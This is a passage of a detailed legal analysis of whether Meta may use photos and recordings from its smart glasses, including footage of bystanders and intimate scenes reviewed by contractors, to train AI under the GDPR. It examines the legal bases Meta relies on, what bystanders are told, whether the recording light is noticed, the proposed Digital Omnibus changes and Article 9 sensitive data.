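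## Whether Meta may use the wearer's footage to train AI

In the Gothenburg example, Meta needs one legal basis for answering the question about the radio and another for showing the photo to an annotator to improve the assistant, a use nobody in the room requested. Its basis for the first is sound. For training, Meta seems to rely on legitimate interests, which permits a necessary use of data unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh it. That argument succeeded in May 2025, when a German court refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts, but it is much weaker for photos taken inside people's homes.

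### Why training needs its own justification

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a company must collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and may not later use the data in a way that is incompatible with them. This stops a company from collecting data for something harmless and then using it however it likes.

Article 6(4) lists what a company has to consider before it reuses data for a new purpose without consent or a law that allows it: the link between the old purpose and the new one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the reuse could affect people, and what safeguards it has.

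For the photo of the radio, some of these factors favour Meta and others don't. Checking whether the assistant named the radio correctly is close to the original purpose, while training a general model for millions of other people is further from it. The photo comes from a private home, shows a guest undressing and will be seen by a stranger, which all counts against Meta. Blurring the guest's face counts in Meta's favour, but not by much if the body stays visible. The photo probably would not pass the test with the guest in it, though a photo of the radio alone would have a fair chance.

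Meta could reply that training was not a new purpose because it told wearers about the training from the start. The compatibility test would then not apply, but Meta would have to show that it had told them, and it would still need a legal basis for the training. Meta did prepare a compatibility assessment for public posts, which the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists among updated documents.

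Lawyers disagree about whether a compatible reuse needs a separate legal basis, because recital 50 of the GDPR suggests that it does not. The disagreement matters little here, because Meta has named legitimate interests as its basis for AI training and so has to meet the conditions for that basis.

### The legal bases that Meta names

In its European policy for the glasses, Meta names different legal bases for different uses:

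| Use of the data | Legal basis | What the wearer can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Running the glasses and answering questions | Contract | Whether to turn the assistant on |
| Improving voice services with recordings and transcripts | Legitimate interests | Whether Meta stores the recordings |
| Improving products with Additional Data | Legitimate interests | Whether to opt in |
| Providing health and fitness services with data from other apps | Consent | Whether to agree |
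| Improving AI with photos from camera questions | None specified for the glasses; legitimate interests in Meta's general statements on AI | Whether to object to AI training |

The last row matters most because those photos are the European material most likely to have reached annotators. Where Meta does not specify a legal basis for the glasses, it refers wearers to its main privacy policy.

Meta's other announcements suggest that its legal basis is legitimate interests. In *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (2024), Meta chose that basis for training on public data and expected to use people's interactions with its AI features later. Meta named the same basis for using "your information to develop and improve AI at Meta" in an email to Facebook and Instagram users, which 9to5Mac reproduced. Reuters' *Meta to use public posts, AI interactions to train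 models in EU* (2025) then reported that Meta would train on public posts and interactions with its AI.

A camera question is an interaction with Meta's AI, so these announcements probably cover the photo that goes with it. Sunglass Hut's guidance supports this reading. It says that Meta trains on European interactions, "voice or otherwise", for multimodal AI, which works with images and sound as well as text. However, its examples of interactions are chat messages, questions and AI-generated pictures, so a customer could read them without thinking of a photo of their own living room.

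Meta asks wearers to opt in to sharing Additional Data but does not call their agreement consent. This is lawful, and asking people helps a company that relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis. But it also means Meta does not commit to meeting the GDPR's conditions for valid consent, even where a wearer would think they had consented.

### Why the contract does not cover training

The wearer's contract is with Meta Platforms Ireland Limited, under supplemental terms last updated in Ireland on 12 September 2025 (Meta, 2025). A company can rely on a contract to process personal data only if the processing is necessary to perform that contract. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about how Facebook combined data from different sources, the Court of Justice held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to something the contract promises the user, so it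 is not enough that the processing is useful to the company or mentioned in the terms.

Analysing the photo passes this test because the assistant can't identify a radio without doing so. Human review afterwards fails it because the wearer already has the answer.

Wearers who refuse to store their voice recordings can still use the assistant, so the service evidently doesn't depend on keeping them. According to Sunglass Hut's guidance, the model behind the glasses' AI features was also not trained on information from users of Meta's apps in the EU, so Meta could build and sell the service without European training data. Meta could argue that the assistant would become worse without training, and that wearers are paying for a good one. But the same argument would let almost any company reuse almost any data, because most services would improve with more information about their users.

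Meta does not seem to disagree, since it names legitimate interests for product improvement.

### What valid consent would require

Kleanthi Sardeli, a data protection lawyer at the campaign group noyb, says that transparency and a legal basis are lacking, and that Meta should need explicit consent to train AI on the recordings. Meta responded by pointing to its published terms.

Publishing terms does not amount to getting consent. Under the GDPR, consent has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Meta's current arrangement would have trouble with every one of these conditions:

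- **Freely given.** Wearers would need to be able to refuse training and still ask about what they see. UploadVR found no way to do this for human review of photos.
- **Specific.** Meta would have to ask about training separately from the terms for using the glasses.
- **Informed.** Wearers would have to know that "improving" the assistant can involve a contractor looking at their photos.
- **Unambiguous.** Wearers would have to do something to agree. PPC Land's account of the Hamburg authority's report describes the reverse, because Meta uses interactions for training until the wearer objects. Recital 32 of the GDPR rules out treating silence or inactivity as consent.
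- **Easy to withdraw.** The Hamburg investigators found the setting for voice storage several menus deep, under the device settings. The app's "Data & Privacy" section, where most people would look for it, offered only an export of their data.

The investigators also found that turning off voice storage stops Meta from saving new recordings but does not delete old ones, which wearers can delete themselves. Until spring 2026, wearers could not delete all their chats with the assistant at once. Deleting the chats still leaves the wearer's questions in a separate voice activity log.

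The GDPR does not require consent if another legal basis applies, so none of this proves that Meta is breaking the law. Sardeli's demand for explicit consent therefore goes beyond the text of the law for ordinary personal data. The demand has a stronger legal basis for intimate footage, because explicit consent is one of the few ways to use specially protected data such as information about a person's sex life.

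Asking wearers would also be practical. The first time a wearer asks the assistant about something they see, the app could ask whether people may look at the photo to improve the assistant, and keep working if the wearer says no. Meta already asks a similar question about Additional Data. Fewer wearers would agree if asked than now don't object, which may be why a company would rather not ask. Even a clear yes from the wearer would not count as the guest's consent.

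### The three-step test for legitimate interests

The remaining legal basis is legitimate interests. To rely on it, a company must show that it is pursuing a legitimate interest, that it needs the personal data to do so, and that people's interests or fundamental rights do not outweigh its own interest. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), it must meet all three conditions. The guidelines cover data collected from public websites, and Reed Smith did not expect the final version before the end of 2026. But the test comes from Article 6 and is the same for glasses.

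The EDPB had already applied the test to AI models in Opinion 28/2024, which it issued in December 2024 at the DPC's request. The Opinion gave authorities criteria for deciding individual cases, rather than approving or forbidding training in general.

Meta should have little difficulty showing a legitimate interest. The EDPB accepted in the Opinion that developing a conversational assistant can be one, and wearers benefit if the assistant misidentifies fewer objects. Meta also reasonably argues that models for Europeans should reflect their languages, geography and culture.

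Necessity is harder to establish, because Meta would have to show that it could not reasonably get the same result in a way that intrudes less on people's privacy. It could pay people to photograph their homes for training, use photos from wearers who have opted in, or remove every picture that contains a person before anyone reviews it. The EDPB's scraping guidelines suggest synthetic data and filters for a similar purpose. Apple made human review of Siri recordings opt-in, which shows that at least one large company thought it could manage with volunteers.

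Meta could reasonably reply that staged photos are neater than real ones and that people who volunteer may live differently from people who don't. An assistant trained only on photos of well-lit objects on tidy shelves will do badly in a real flat. This may justify using some real photos, but it does not explain why Meta would need photos of naked people.

Whether Meta's interest outweighs people's rights depends heavily on what wearers can reasonably expect. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, authorities should consider the relationship between the person and the company, the context in which the company collected the data, and whether the data were public. The EDPB added that mentioning AI training in a privacy policy does not necessarily mean that people can reasonably expect it. This is a serious problem for Meta, whose defence relies largely on its terms.

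Some evidence favours Meta. Wearers know they are talking to an AI service, and many people probably have a vague idea that such services learn from their users. The Hamburg investigators also found few accidental activations. The glasses responded almost only to the wearer's voice. False triggers came from similar-sounding words such as "metamorphosis", and the system could usually detect the mistake and stop. Unintended photos may therefore be rarer than critics fear.

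The wearer does not see the photo in their camera roll, so they can't check what else it shows. Objecting later is a limited remedy. In the email to users, Meta promised to apply any objection it honoured "from then on", but changing a setting does not remove what a model has already learned from a photo. According to PPC Land, the Hamburg authority was concerned that people could sometimes extract personal data from a trained model.

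The GDPR may also cover the finished model. Euronews (2024) reported that under Opinion 28/2024, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of identifying people through its data is "insignificant". If Meta's model does not meet that standard, Meta has GDPR duties for the model as well as for the photos.

The Court of Justice was sceptical about a similar argument in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*. It accepted that improving a product can be a legitimate interest, but doubted that this could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of Facebook's processing and its effect on users who could not reasonably expect it. The case concerned data from outside Facebook, such as visits to other websites, so it does not settle the question for people who send Meta a photo themselves.

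Meta's argument for training AI on a photo that shows only a radio might well succeed, but the argument looks very weak if the photo also shows an undressed guest in the background. Meta can't easily separate the two kinds of photo, because it first has to examine a photo to learn what is in it. Its legal position therefore depends heavily on a filter that, according to the annotators, sometimes fails.

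### What the decisions on public posts do and don't settle

Meta's best precedents are two events of May 2025, when it was about to start training on European users' public posts.

The DPC had been discussing the plan with Meta since March 2024, and Meta paused the training in June 2024 after the DPC raised concerns. Meta revised its proposal after Opinion 28/2024, and the DPC listed the improvements in its statement of 21 May 2025. Meta had notified users in both 2024 and 2025, simplified the objection form, given people more time to make their posts private, and added measures such as de-identification and filters. The DPC also required Meta to report on how well the safeguards worked, and expected the report in October 2025.

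The DPC described what Meta had changed and said it would keep monitoring, but it did not declare the training lawful. In its statement, the DPC addressed public content that adults had shared on Facebook and Instagram, and noted that private posts were "not in scope". It did not assess questions to the AI assistant or photos from the glasses.

Two days later, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected a German consumer association's request for an emergency injunction against the training. According to PPC Land, the court found that Meta had a legitimate interest in training on public profile data. This helps Meta more than the DPC's statement does, because a court accepted the legal basis. But the court was ruling on an emergency request, and its decision does not bind courts in other countries.

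The Hamburg authority, which took part in the Cologne hearing, does not think the ruling applies to the glasses. The people in that case were registered users who had deliberately made their posts public, and Meta had informed them and given them a way to object. None of this is true of a guest in the background of a photo.

Like a Facebook user who posts publicly, the wearer has an account and can object, but the wearer has not made the photo public. Meta has repeatedly promised not to train on private messages between friends and family, and its 2025 plan excluded private posts. A photo of someone's bedroom is more like those than like a public post. Meta could point out that the wearer did send the photo to Meta's own AI rather than to a friend, but asking the AI to identify a radio does not make the photo public.

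PPC Land reports that in separate proceedings, a German court found that Meta's training on public posts included children's data despite protections for minors. Keeping children's data out of training would be at least as hard with footage from glasses that people wear at home with their families.

PPC Land also mentions an August 2025 survey in which only 7% of German Meta users wanted the company to use their data for AI. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the legal test gives more weight to what users could reasonably expect, and people can expect a practice they dislike.

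### What regulators have said about training on glasses footage

Regulators have been much more sceptical about AI training on glasses footage than on public posts. Reuter (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*, reported the Hamburg authority's finding that Meta regularly lacks a legal basis for this training. MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026) summarised the finding similarly. The authority's reasons mostly concern bystanders, who do not know about the training, have no relationship with Meta and cannot object in time.

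The EDPB's October 2026 statement leans toward the same conclusion. Rijo reports that the EDPB considers consent from non-users hard to obtain, and legitimate interests "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for AI training. This does not rule out either legal basis, and the EDPB called its statement preliminary. Still, it is the common view of the authorities that would have to decide on a complaint, and Meta would need a detailed explanation to overcome it.

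Neither document settles whether Meta may train on a recording that contains only the wearer's own data, such as a question asked aloud in an empty room. Meta's position is strongest in this case, particularly if the wearer has chosen to store voice recordings.

A Dutch court may rule before Meta's lead authority does. On 26 November 2026, Dutch groups including the consumer organisation Consumentenbond asked a court in Amsterdam to halt sales of the glasses and bar Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, expected a ruling by 24 December.

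### What Meta has to tell wearers

Meta has to inform wearers whichever legal basis it uses. Article 12 of the GDPR requires the information to be concise, easy to find and in plain language. Article 13 lists what it must contain, including the purposes and legal basis, the recipients or categories of recipients, and how long Meta will keep the data or how it will decide that. If Meta relies on legitimate interests, it also has to say what those interests are. Wearers should get this information when Meta collects the data, and again before Meta uses the data for a new purpose.

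Article 13 does not explicitly mention human review. Meta could therefore argue that it has done enough by disclosing that it improves its products and shares data with service providers. But many people who agree to "improving products" would picture a computer processing their footage. In their 2018 transparency guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities gave similar wording, "We may use your personal data to develop new services", as an example of poor practice.

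Under Meta's European policy, if the wearer turns on storage of voice recordings, Meta uses "machine learning and trained reviewers" to process them and shares the data with outside vendors. The part of the policy about the glasses has no similar sentence about photos, so a careful reader could conclude that people listen to some recordings but do not look at any pictures. The Swedish report was alarming because it described people looking at wearers' images.

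Meta lists "third-party vendors and service providers" as recipients. Article 13 allows a company to name categories instead of individual firms, so leaving out Sama was not in itself a breach. But under the 2018 guidelines, companies that name only categories should be as specific as possible, including about the recipients' industry and location. "Contractors who label images" would be much more informative to a wearer than "vendors".

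Meta is vaguest about how long it keeps the data. Its disclosure about data from the glasses says it keeps the data for as long as it needs them to provide its products, comply with the law or protect its own or others' interests. Under the transparency guidelines, a general promise to keep data for as long as necessary is not enough, because people can't work out from it what will happen to theirs. It is also unclear whether the disclosure covers photos, because the file formats Meta gives as examples include audio and text but no images.

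Wearers also have to piece the information together from the glasses policy, the main privacy policy, a voice notice, an FAQ and separate AI terms. The documents change too. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, reported that Meta extended Facebook's privacy policy in December 2025 to cover its generative AI features, though such policies can differ between regions.

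Splitting information into layers is legal and often sensible, because people don't want to read a full policy on a pair of glasses. But the first layer has to contain whatever would surprise people most. This surely includes the fact that a stranger may look at the photo, which Meta could state in one sentence on the screen where the wearer turns on the assistant. Sardeli's criticism of the lack of transparency is therefore more convincing than Meta's reply that the information is in its terms.

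### How the Digital Omnibus would change the rules

The Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's proposal of November 2025 to amend several EU digital laws, would add rules on AI training to the GDPR. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. The two texts differ mainly on what happens when someone objects:

| | GDPR today | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
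|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interests as a basis for AI training | Possible, but the GDPR does not mention AI training | Expressly recognised | Expressly recognised |
| Right to object to the training | The person objects on grounds relating to their situation; the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue | Unconditional | As today, under Article 21 |

Recognising legitimate interests in the text would have a limited effect, because the EDPB already accepts that a company can rely on them for AI training. Meta could defend its choice of legal basis more easily. It would still have to show that it needs the photos and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest, both of which are difficult to show for home footage.

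The right to object would make a bigger practical difference. The Commission's proposal would let a wearer tell Meta to stop, while the Council's text would let Meta continue despite the objection in some circumstances. Sardeli told Soares that this would mean "diminishing the users' control over their personal data" and would let companies continue training "without obstacles".

The first half of that criticism is fair if the Council's text is compared with the Commission's proposal. Compared with current law, the Council's text leaves the right to object roughly unchanged, since there is not yet an unconditional right to object to AI training. "Without obstacles" is too strong, because even under Article 21 a company that wants to continue has to show compelling grounds that override the person's interests, and it is hard to think of such grounds for keeping one particular photo of somebody's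 living room.

The Omnibus would also change the rules on sensitive data, which matter more for the intimate clips. Parliament and the Council must agree on a single text before any of these changes become law, and on 2 December 2026 Soares still described them as proposals. Until the changes take effect, Meta has to justify its training under the current GDPR. A later amendment would not normally legalize anything it did with European photos in 2025.

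## How people caught on camera are protected

The GDPR protects the image of the overnight guest in Gothenburg, even though the guest has no Meta account, has accepted no terms and cannot open the app's privacy settings. In an answer about smart glasses to Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2022), an Irish minister said that people "continue to retain their rights under the GDPR" whatever the technology.

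Meta therefore needs a legal basis for using the guest's data as well as the wearer's, and must inform the guest too. It has a reasonable case for briefly analysing the picture to identify the radio, but a poor one for showing the guest to an annotator or training a model on the picture. The guest can learn little about any of this from the light on the frame.

### Why the wearer cannot consent for other people

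Consent under the GDPR has to come from the person whose data the company uses. The wearer can agree to Meta's use of the wearer's own voice, but cannot consent for a guest or a passer-by. Terms requiring wearers to ask the people around them would not solve this, because a wearer's promise to ask does not mean that the guest has agreed. Article 7 also requires a company that relies on consent to be able to prove it, and Meta has no record of whom a wearer asked.

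A wearer could in principle collect valid consent for Meta. According to PPC Land, the Hamburg authority thinks this would take an announcement, a visible sign or something similar before recording starts. People nearby would also have to understand that the picture may go to Meta AI and, unless the wearer has objected, be used to train its models. A wearer could explain this to one guest in a living room, though it would take a while. It would not work on a tram, where new people get on at every stop and anyone who wants to refuse has to move out of view.

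Asking for consent after recording doesn't work either. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) quotes the EDPB's view that such consent "would not be valid". Sardeli, the noyb lawyer, told Soares that people who want to opt out must first learn about the recording, then approach the wearer and ask them to delete it. Even if the wearer agrees, they may delete only the copy on the phone, while Meta keeps the one it received.

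### Whether legitimate interests can cover bystanders

That leaves legitimate interests as the possible legal basis. Meta has to pass the same test as it does for wearers, but bystanders get nothing from the service and have no relationship with the company, so the balance starts out less favourable to Meta.

Meta's strongest case for relying on legitimate interest is using a picture to answer the wearer's question. Article 6 lets a company rely on someone else's legitimate interest as well as its own, so the wearer's wish to identify a radio counts. A visually impaired person who uses the glasses to find their way can have a much stronger interest. The Hamburg authority accepts that this interest may sometimes outweigh a bystander's, partly because a cane or guide dog often lets others recognise the situation. Meta keeps photos from camera questions, and its glasses policy gives no period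 for deleting them, whereas the intrusion would usually be small if Meta deleted each picture seconds after analysing it.

The EDPB is much more sceptical about later uses. SmarterArticles reports that the EDPB's doubts about AI training extend to any commercial use beyond the service the wearer asked for. Human review to improve the assistant seems to be one such use. The EDPB reasons that bystanders would not expect these uses, especially when they do not know about the recording. Better notice would therefore help both bystanders and Meta's legal case, at least where people can walk away.

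The Hamburg authority found that Meta's objection procedure for bystanders is more cumbersome than the one for wearers and does not apply to data Meta has already used.

#### What people expect

People who expect to appear in the background of a stranger's photo don't necessarily expect a contractor to examine it for a technology company. Meta could fairly argue that people in city centres are used to being photographed and that few of them mind, but this doesn't extend to how the pictures are used afterwards. France's data protection authority, CNIL, adds in *Smart glasses* (2026) that people can see someone take out a phone and point it, whereas the glasses film whatever the wearer looks at.

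Between 22 and 29 January 2026, CNIL surveyed 2,128 people online, a sample meant to represent French adults. Of these, 67% thought smart glasses put people's privacy at risk. Respondents worried about consent, about misuse such as deepfakes, and about what happens to the data. The survey ended a month before the Swedish newspapers published their investigation, so the reports from Nairobi cannot have caused these worries.

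Other surveys found similar unease. *Die Zukunft des Sehens?* (Schmidt, 2026) reports that 76% of Germans questioned for the digital industry association Bitkom did not want others to record them with smart glasses, although 43% were interested in wearing a pair. *Umfrage zeigt* (APA-OTS, 2026) reports that 69% of people aged 16 and over in Austria felt uneasy when someone near them wore smart glasses. The campaign group #aufstehn, which commissioned the Austrian survey, wants a ban, so it has a reason to make the glasses look unpopular that Bitkom does not have.

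These surveys, like the survey of German Meta users about AI training, show what people dislike, not what they can reasonably expect. Meta could even cite them to argue that people who worry about the glasses already know what the glasses do. That argument would be weak, because someone can know that camera glasses exist without knowing that the person across the room is wearing them.

Following a proposal from CNIL, the EDPB also commissioned *The connected gaze*, a study of how people use the glasses and how others see the risks. A digital sociologist wrote it, drawing on examples from interviews. According to the EDPB's summary, people sometimes use the glasses to watch one another and to gather evidence. Some wearers are much better at using them than others, and the study found an imbalance of power between wearers and the people they record. The interviews can't establish how common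 any of this is, but they give reason to doubt that recordings among friends and family are harmless, which matters for a guest in somebody's home.

#### The street, the home and the changing room

Asking the glasses about a building when a few distant pedestrians are in view probably passes the test, as long as Meta uses the picture only to answer. Asking about a particular pedestrian is harder to justify. The Hamburg authority is stricter and thinks the balance favours the bystander in most everyday situations, unless the wearer makes people aware they are being recorded. MLex summarises the authority's conclusion as a general bar on recording anyone outside the wearer's close family and friends.

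A guest has most reason to expect privacy in a home, where they expect only the host to see them. CNIL points out that under French criminal law, recording someone in a private place without their consent can bring a year in prison and a €45,000 fine. But the GDPR's household exemption is also most likely to cover the wearer in a home, so Meta may be the only party with GDPR duties to the guest.

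The EDPB counts changing rooms, toilets, swimming pools, medical facilities and schools among especially sensitive places. If a blind swimmer in a changing room asks the assistant where the free lockers are, answering might be defensible as long as no picture is stored, because the swimmer has a genuine interest. Keeping the picture to improve the assistant would not be defensible, since Meta could train it to recognise lockers from pictures of empty rooms.

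In any of these places, Article 6 requires companies to give a bystander's interests particular weight when the bystander is a child. A small child cannot understand the recording light or send Meta an objection, and the child's parents may not be there. When a picture arrives, Meta does not know the ages of the people in it, so the company would have to look for children before it could keep them out of review and training.

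### What Meta has to tell the people in the picture

The duty to inform applies whichever legal basis Meta uses. The GDPR has two versions of it, and they differ most in their timing:

| | Article 13 | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The company collects the data from the person | The company gets the data from another source |
| When the company must inform the person | When it collects the data | Within a month at the latest, and sooner if it contacts the person or passes the data on before then |
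| Main exceptions | The person already has the information | The same, and also cases where informing the person is impossible or would take disproportionate effort |

A company would usually prefer Article 14 to apply to people it films, because it gains time and may not have to contact them at all. Stockholm's public transport company, SL, had its ticket inspectors wear cameras that recorded sound and images throughout their shifts. The cameras soon overwrote the footage unless someone saved it (Pingen, 2026, *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport*). According to PPC Land's *Body cameras require immediate disclosure under GDPR, EU court rules*, the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, fined SL 16 million kronor in June 2021 for several breaches of the GDPR. One of them was giving passengers too little information. SL replied that Article 14 applied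 because it had collected the data indirectly.

The EU Court of Justice rejected that reply on 18 December 2025, in Case C-422/24. According to its press release, *GDPR* (2025), the Court held that a company that observes someone collects data directly from that person, even if the person does nothing and is unaware of it. Article 13 therefore applied, and SL had to inform passengers immediately. It could put the most important information on a warning sign and the rest somewhere easy to find.

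The ruling almost exactly fits an employer whose staff wear smart glasses at work. A shop that gives the glasses to its security guards, for example, is in the same position as SL.

Meta's position is less clear, because the wearer does not work for Meta. The Court said that Article 14 covers a company that has no direct contact with the person and gets the data from another source. Meta could say that it is such a company and that the wearer is the source. But with a camera question, Meta's software takes and sends the picture, and it is odd to call the wearer the source of a picture the wearer has not seen. Article 13 therefore seems to fit camera questions better, while Article 14 fits an old holiday photo that the wearer uploads. The Court did not have to decide either point.

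If Article 13 applies, Meta must give the guest the same information it must give the wearer. It has to tell the guest, when the photo is taken, who is collecting the data and why, and make the rest of the information easy to find.

Article 14 would still require Meta to inform the guest by the time an annotator first opened the picture, because the GDPR's definition of a recipient includes contractors. Meta would reasonably answer that it does not know who the guest is. Article 11 does not require a company to identify people merely to inform them, and using face recognition to find the guest's address would be worse than not informing them. But a company that relies on this exception must protect people in other ways, including by making the information public.

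Meta's privacy policy is on its website, but hardly anyone will look it up because they see a stranger in sunglasses. SmarterArticles quotes the EDPB's conclusion that privacy notices "do not seem sufficient or appropriate to inform non-users". In practice, this leaves the glasses' recording light as the only notice to bystanders.

### Whether people notice the recording light

In September 2021 Facebook, as Meta was then called, launched its first camera glasses with Ray-Ban in Ireland and Italy. Within days the Irish and Italian authorities objected to the "very small indicator light" meant to show that the glasses were recording. In a statement published by the Data Protection Commission (2021), they accepted that phones also record strangers, but noted that people can generally see a phone. Neither Facebook nor Ray-Ban had shown them thorough field tests of whether the light alerted people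 that they were being recorded. The authorities asked Facebook to demonstrate that it did and to run a public information campaign.

*Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses a Hit but Face Privacy Concerns* reports that Meta and EssilorLuxottica then enlarged the light and made it blink. This addressed the light's size but not the request for evidence that people notice it.

The Hamburg authority's tests suggest that people nearby often don't notice the glasses' indicator light. The authority mainly examined a model from 2023, two years after the objection, and found the light practically invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. Indoors, it worked only for people who stood close to the wearer and looked straight at the frame. The light on this model glows only dimly when the wearer asks the assistant about the surroundings. PPC Land reports that on the second generation it doesn't come on at all for such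 questions. CNIL also notes that some uses don't trigger an indicator light.

The light on Meta's glasses is most visible when the wearer takes an ordinary photo or video, which may never leave the phone. It is least visible, or off, when the wearer asks the assistant a question, which sends a picture to Meta. For Meta's AI, this gap matters more than how bright the light is.

People also have to know what the light means. Soares reports that in a survey of adults by HateAid, the German organisation behind the criminal complaint against Meta's managers, 61% did not correctly recognise the light as a recording signal and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. Soares does not give the sample size or say how the survey presented the light, and a close-up photograph, a video and a real pair of glasses across a room could produce quite different results. HateAid also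 campaigns for a sales ban, so it has an interest in a high figure. Even so, the 61% figure would have to be far too high for the light to count as reliable notice, and Hamburg's physical tests also suggest that the light is not reliable.

*Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports that Germany's Federal Network Agency considers the light recognisable and therefore sees no grounds for banning the glasses at present. The agency disagrees with other authorities partly because it was assessing the glasses under a different law, which prohibits spying devices disguised as everyday objects. A light could be visible enough to keep the glasses from counting as a disguised camera and still not tell people who receives the picture. Luxembourg's data protection authority, CNPD, says that an indicator light alone cannot satisfy the GDPR's duty to inform.

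### The signals the EDPB wants and Meta's reply

In its October 2026 statement, the EDPB asks for several improvements, which SmarterArticles and the EDPB's press release describe:

- lights that people can see in many lighting conditions
- sounds, such as a shutter click
- voice activation, so that people nearby hear the command
- alerts on the phones of people who have chosen to receive them
- frames that look different from ordinary glasses

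These signals should be difficult or impossible for wearers to disable, and the glasses should not record while the indicator is covered. The EDPB adds that people with impaired sight may miss a light, and that others can mistake a white light for a reflection.

Of these measures, distinctive frames would probably work best, but Meta has an obvious commercial reason to resist them, since looking like ordinary Ray-Bans is much of the product's appeal. A shutter click would alert people who are looking away. Phone alerts would protect only those who had signed up for them, which excludes most of the people who have never heard of the glasses. Voice activation already exists, but it has become less informative, because "look and tell me" hinted at a camera and "what is this?" does not.

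Meta's public replies have focused on wearers who hide the light. The company says the light turns on when someone takes a photo or video, and that the glasses include technology to stop people covering it, according to Politis' *Europe Sounds Alarm Over Smart Glasses*. The Hamburg investigators got around this with certain stickers and paint that let through enough light to fool the sensor. The glasses also checked for a cover only at the start of a video, so a wearer could cover the light a moment later and keep filming.

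SmarterArticles describes a hobbyist who charged $60 to disable the glasses' recording light while leaving the camera working. By July 2026 Meta was updating the glasses to switch off the camera if someone had tampered with the light. This helps protect people from voyeurs, but not from being recorded by accident when an honest wearer asks the assistant a question.

### What the guest in Gothenburg would know

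In the example, nobody has covered the light or is trying to film the guest. On second-generation glasses, the light stays off while the wearer asks about the radio. On the older model, it glows dimly across the room from the guest, who is undressing and may not notice it.

A guest who hears the question and knows the glasses well might realise that the glasses have just taken a picture. But the guest would not learn that Meta keeps the picture, that a contractor may look at it, or that the contractor may be in Kenya. The wearer cannot tell the guest, because the wearer does not know that the guest is in the photo, and Meta does not know whom to tell. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who runs HateAid, described the problem to Soares as a question: "Do you know that you are filmed?" A guest who does not know can hardly exercise their rights to see the picture, object to its use or complain about it.

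A notice is unlikely to reach the guest in time, so Meta would have to protect the guest before anyone opens the picture. Article 25 of the GDPR requires companies to build such protection into their products. Meta could delete the photo once the assistant has named the radio, or keep every picture with a person in it out of human review. It could do either without identifying anyone. The Hamburg investigators found that Meta's software already detects faces in some images and masks them before storing the images locally, so Meta has at least part of the technology needed to detect the guest.

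## When intimate footage counts as specially protected data

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids companies to use data about certain matters, including a person's health and sex life, unless one of ten exceptions applies. A clip of two people having sex clearly falls under this ban. A photo of the guest undressing in Gothenburg is a less certain case, because the Court of Justice has read the article more broadly than the EDPB did in its guidelines on video. Where the ban applies, none of the exceptions appears to cover Meta's use of bystanders' data.

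### The ban and its exceptions

The GDPR calls the information that Article 9 protects special-category data. It consists of data about a person's:

- racial or ethnic origin
- political opinions
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- trade union membership
- genetic characteristics
- biometric features, if a company uses them to identify the person uniquely
- health
- sex life or sexual orientation

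A company that uses such data needs an Article 9 exception in addition to a legal basis under Article 6. The Court of Justice confirmed this in 2023 in a German case about an employee's health data, and the EDPB repeats it in its draft guidelines on web scraping. This is a problem for Meta because contracts and legitimate interests are legal bases under Article 6 but not exceptions under Article 9. Even if Meta established a legitimate interest in training AI, it would still need an exception for the intimate clips.

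Norway's data protection authority fined the advertising company Xandr for breaking both rules. Europrivacy reports that the authority found Xandr had no legal basis and had also used data about sexual orientation without a valid exemption. The authority considered the breaches at least negligent.

Most of the ten exceptions cover matters unrelated to smart glasses, such as medical care, employment law, court cases, public health, emergencies, and the members of churches and unions. The exception for scientific research needs a basis in EU or national law, so Meta could not use it just by calling its product development "research". That leaves explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public".

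### Sorting the reported footage

Besides nudity, sex and bank cards, annotators mentioned conversations about crimes and protests, and Fortune (2026) reports that they saw sensitive financial documents. The GDPR treats these quite differently:

| Reported material | Special-category data? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People having sex | Yes | The clip directly shows their sex life |
| A wearer watching pornography | Very probably | It can reveal sexual interests or orientation |
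| Someone naked or undressing | Disputed | It depends on what else the picture reveals |
| Someone using the toilet | Disputed | It may reveal a health condition |
| A bank card | No | Article 9 does not list financial data |
| A face | Not as biometric data, unless software processes it to identify the person | An ordinary photo of a face is not biometric data |
| A conversation about a protest | Often | It can reveal someone's political opinions |
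| A conversation about a crime | No | Article 10 has separate rules on criminal offences |

Nudity is difficult to classify. A naked body does not by itself reveal anything about a person's sex life, since people undress to shower. But the footage may also show an insulin pump, a catheter or a surgical scar, which can reveal information about health, or a second person in the bed, which can indicate sexual activity. The classification can therefore vary between clips, and a company cannot determine it before examining the footage.

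Some data is risky even though it isn't on the Article 9 list, such as a bank card number. In their guidelines on data protection impact assessments, the European authorities class financial data that could be used for payment fraud as data of a highly personal nature. Meta has to protect a readable card number accordingly, but it doesn't need an Article 9 exception to process one. A bank statement can fall under Article 9 if it lists a union subscription or a payment to a fertility clinic.

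Under recital 51 of the GDPR, a photo of a face becomes biometric data only when someone processes it with technical means that allow unique identification. Software that blurs faces doesn't meet this test because it only needs to detect that a face is there, but software that compared a face with a database of named people would. People also call faces sensitive in the everyday sense, which causes confusion. *Privacy risks and GDPR compliance issues linked to Meta's smart glasses* (Dibrani, Fritzon and colleagues, 2026), a question from members of the European Parliament to the Commission, counts facial images among the sensitive data that Meta says it anonymises.

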